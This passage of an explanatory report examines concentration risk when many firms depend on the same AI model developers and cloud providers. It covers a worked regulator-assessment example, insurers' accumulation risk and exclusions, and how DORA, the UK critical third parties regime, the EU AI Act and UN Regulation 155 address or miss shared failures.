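When protection costs $185, a fine of slightly more than $5 on unprotected firms would make protection the cheaper choice even for a firm with an unprotected partner. If protection cost $250, the fine would have to exceed $70. Making firms pay for the breaches they pass on would also work in theory, because protection would then be worth $300 to a firm with a protected partner. But someone would have to prove where each breach began, which can be difficult. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, investigators needed many months to establish which bag had held the bomb and where that bag had come from.

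Sometimes a few firms can change what all the others do. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) shows when this happens among firms that differ from one another. In AI, a few very large customers might have this effect by refusing to connect their agents to unprotected ones.

### What a company can't see by itself

A company knows its direct suppliers from its contracts. If it has ten, and every supplier has ten of its own, the company could depend on 100 suppliers at the second step and 1,000 at the third.

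Knowledge about an AI system is also scattered along this chain. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a model's developer knows many of its limitations but not how customers will use it. Customers may not know about faults found earlier in the chain, because suppliers may keep them confidential. Suppliers may also not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks appear only when parts from different suppliers start working together, so nobody could have reported them earlier.

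Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators hold each company in the chain responsible according to what it contributes, knows and controls. The business that uses the AI would still carry the main responsibility. Microsoft funded the research, and a large supplier benefits when its customers carry the main responsibility, although the proposal also goes against suppliers' interests by giving them some of it.

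Even a company that could trace all its own suppliers wouldn't know which other companies also use them, and its rivals have little reason to tell it.

### Assessing a whole system

An assessor who can question every company can find dependencies that none of them sees. Suppose a regulator asks five payment companies which developers supply the models for their AI agents:

| Company | Share of payments | Main developer | Backup developer |
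|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | X | Y |
| B | 25% | Y | X |
| C | 20% | X | None |
| D | 15% | Z | Y |
| E | 10% | Z | None |

The regulator then asks the developers where they run their models. X and Y both rent computers from a cloud company called North, and Z rents from a different one.

The next step is to look for dependencies that several companies share. If developer X fails, A switches to Y and only C stops, so 20% of payments are lost. If North fails, X and Y both go down, so A, B and C all stop and 75% of payments are lost. A and B had each paid for a backup, but they would not have learned from their own contracts that these backups depended on North.

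The regulator can now estimate the damage from joint failures. Suppose North has a 1% chance each year of failing for a day, and each developer has a 2% chance of failing for a day for reasons unrelated to North. Ignoring the tiny chance of two such failures on the same day, the average loss is only about 1.35% of one day's payments per year, but once a century, on average, the country loses three-quarters of a day's payments.

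Testing a scenario can reveal problems that the lists don't show. When X fails and A switches to Y, developer Y has to handle 55% of all payments instead of 25%. If Y doesn't have the capacity, it fails too. B then has no working backup, and 75% of payments stop although nothing is wrong at North. A would miss this if it rehearsed the switch on its own, because Y could easily handle A's test on an ordinary day.

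The regulator also has to repeat the exercise. If developer Z moves its models to North, a failure there will stop all five companies, even though none of them has changed supplier.

A real assessment would cover thousands of companies, some of which would give wrong or outdated answers, and the failure rates would be partly guesswork. But the regulator can discover that three companies depend on North without knowing any failure rates.

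### How insurers count shared failures

Insurers call this problem *accumulation risk*, the risk that one event brings claims from many customers at once. Trout and colleagues want insurers to record which model developers, cloud companies, tools and data sources their customers' agents rely on, and how agents at different companies connect. They say nobody tracks this systematically. Insurers could then write scenarios and estimate their losses in, for example, the worst year in 100 or 250. The Lloyd's insurance market and researchers at Cambridge have already done this for cyberattacks, and cyber insurers have modelled large cloud outages for years.

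The sums can be large because a few developers supply most AI agents. If an insurer's 1,000 customers matched the whole market in their use of AI, at least 267 would rely on the largest model developer. If each policy paid up to $10 million, a single fault at that developer could cost the insurer up to about $2.7 billion.

Insurers may already carry much of this risk without having priced it. As of March 2026, over 90% of their exposure to AI agents came from policies that don't mention AI, such as general liability and cyber insurance. Many insurers are now excluding this risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved more than 80%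 of such forms.

A few specialist insurers sell policies for AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. The largest corporate users will need ten to a hundred times that. Insurers are also excluding large outages at model developers from coverage, as Trout and colleagues advise.

These exclusions can be hard to apply. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the insurer may blame the model while the customer blames a faulty setting, and often they can't settle the dispute without detailed logs. They can also disagree about how many events occurred. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Suppose a policy pays up to $5 million per event, and a fault in a model causes ten losses of $2 million each. The insurer owes $5 million if the losses count as one event and $20 million if they count as ten.

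Excluding a risk also leaves an insurer with less reason to reduce it. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, a single insurer that covered both firms could require both to buy protection and lower each premium by the full $200. An insurer that covers only one of them can't control the other, so it can offer only $180. Real insurers compete, and they have often kept their data to themselves. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that some have even helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They therefore want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents, and insurers to pool their data. The lead author's employer would profit from a bigger market for AI insurance, but this account of insurers' past behaviour is critical of the industry.

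Trout and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. Most companies that build AI products keep a backup from another developer, and developers fix flaws quickly. As of July 2026, no attack on a weakness common to all AI agents had caused a major loss. But Cloudflare's outage showed that backups offer less protection than they seem to.

### What the rules require, and of whom

Four sets of rules deal with parts of the problem:

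| Rules | In application | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Since January 2025 | Financial firms and the suppliers that authorities designate as critical |
| UK critical third parties regime | Since January 2025 | Suppliers to finance that the Treasury designates |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
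| UN Regulation 155 | In the EU, for all new cars since July 2024 | Carmakers |

DORA comes closest to a system-wide assessment. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. For the firms' most important functions, the register must also list key subcontractors. The authorities collect these registers every year and use them to decide which suppliers are critical. They can then inspect those suppliers and fine any that refuse to cooperate. They can only recommend that a supplier fix a weakness, but as a last resort national regulators can make financial firms stop using that supplier.

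The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank rented an Anthropic model through Amazon, the authorities could inspect Amazon's service but had no such power over Anthropic.

A register of contracts also omits anything companies use without a contract. A bank could rely on LiteLLM and an open-weight model such as Qwen without listing either.

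The British regime requires designated suppliers to do more of the work themselves. They must map the people, technology and other suppliers behind their services, test how they would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to regulators and customers. But these duties apply only once the Treasury designates a company. By January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, it had not designated any, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee was urging it to act. The committee also called for AI stress tests, as Trout and colleagues have since done.

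The EU's AI Act applies to model developers directly and isn't limited to finance. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, a threshold that the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly exceed. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk, partly based on how many businesses use it. The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any systemic risks the tests reveal. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

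These duties focus much more on what one model might do than on how many companies would stop if it failed. An official code of practice to help developers comply names four risks they must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. A shared outage isn't one of the four, though developers must look for other risks too. A company that adapts someone else's model, as Airbnb adapted Qwen, normally takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Trout and colleagues say that much of the incident data collected under the Act will reach only regulators, so insurers and customers can't learn from it.

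UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to show that they can manage cybersecurity throughout a car's life before they can get new models approved. They have to consider attacks on their online servers as well as on the cars, manage risks from their suppliers, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. That should help against flaws like the one in Subaru's online service. But the United States doesn't apply the regulation, and it covers AI developers only indirectly, as suppliers to carmakers. Approval authorities also assess each carmaker separately, and China's new robotaxi standard deals with one car at a time, so nobody has to work out how many of a city's cars a flaw in a shared chip could stop.

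A developer could therefore comply with the AI Act, and its customers with their own industries' rules, without anyone having counted how many hospitals, airlines and shops would stop operating at the same time.

### Proposals in the United States

The American government recommended a centre where companies could share information about AI security threats, but the plan seems to have stalled, according to Trout and colleagues. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants AI designated as critical infrastructure and argues that existing rules don't adequately manage risks to the whole sector. Its proposal would put the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and the designation would give AI companies access to federal services and resources, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). These changes would make it easier to collect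 information about shared suppliers, but designation alone doesn't require anyone to fix a weakness.

In a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Pendleton and colleagues propose applying the lessons of earlier technologies to AI in critical infrastructure. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues fear the same is happening with AI, with higher stakes. They want federal and state governments, companies and other organisations to act before AI is so deeply embedded that changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They think the AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost of making systems more resilient.

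One of the three, Bob Kolasky, gives a more specific list in a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*. He calls for mapping the infrastructure behind AI, strengthening it, and stress-testing it to make sure one failed component can't bring down the rest. This is close to the assessment of the five payment companies. Kolasky is also an executive at Exiger, which sells software for managing supply-chain risks and could gain from such requirements.

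The argument for acting early is good where dependence is hard to reverse, as the expensive replacement of Huawei's network equipment showed. It supports mapping dependence more than it supports detailed technical rules, because a map can be updated when suppliers change. If a technical standard is written into law too soon, companies may have to keep taking precautions that no longer reduce the risk.

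### The case against more regulation

Rules meant to reduce dependence on a few suppliers can increase it. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that overlapping regulations slow the building of infrastructure and concentrate the market, which creates single points of failure for the whole country. One reason is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of annual revenue for a supplier with $10 billion in revenue and 25% for one with $20 million. The smaller supplier may leave the market, and its customers will probably move to a larger one.

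This objection is strong against rules that treat all suppliers alike, but weaker against DORA's oversight of critical suppliers or the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, which fall mainly on big companies. DORA could still discourage variety, because a bank that adds a small second supplier has another contract to check and register. American Security Project does support some regulation, in the form of federal security standards for data centres and an authority to coordinate their dependence on power and water.

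Regulation also costs money to write and enforce. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* describes how Kunreuther and Heal would keep the cost down by combining rules with insurance and inspections by outside firms. Insurers could then charge less to companies that passed an inspection, and the government would need fewer inspectors. This works only if insurers cover the risk, and many are now excluding it.

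A safety rule can also create a new weakness. In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, O'Grady (2026) argues that an American bill requiring shutdown switches for AI agents would endanger the infrastructure the switches were supposed to protect. O'Grady compares the switches to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the American government.

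A register of dependencies is less dangerous than a switch, because a thief who steals it still has to break into something. But it would save an attacker a lot of work. The five companies' separate lists reveal little, but combining them in one table shows that one cloud company supports 75% of payments, which is useful to both a regulator and an attacker.

Some of this information is already public, since suppliers advertise their big customers and every large outage reveals who depended on whom. Without a register, a patient attacker could still find those dependencies, but the companies and their regulators would be unaware of many of them. Regulators can reduce the danger by storing the combined register separately from the networks it describes and letting few people see it. They can tell A and B privately that their backups depend on North, and publish only how much of the industry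 relies on a single supplier.
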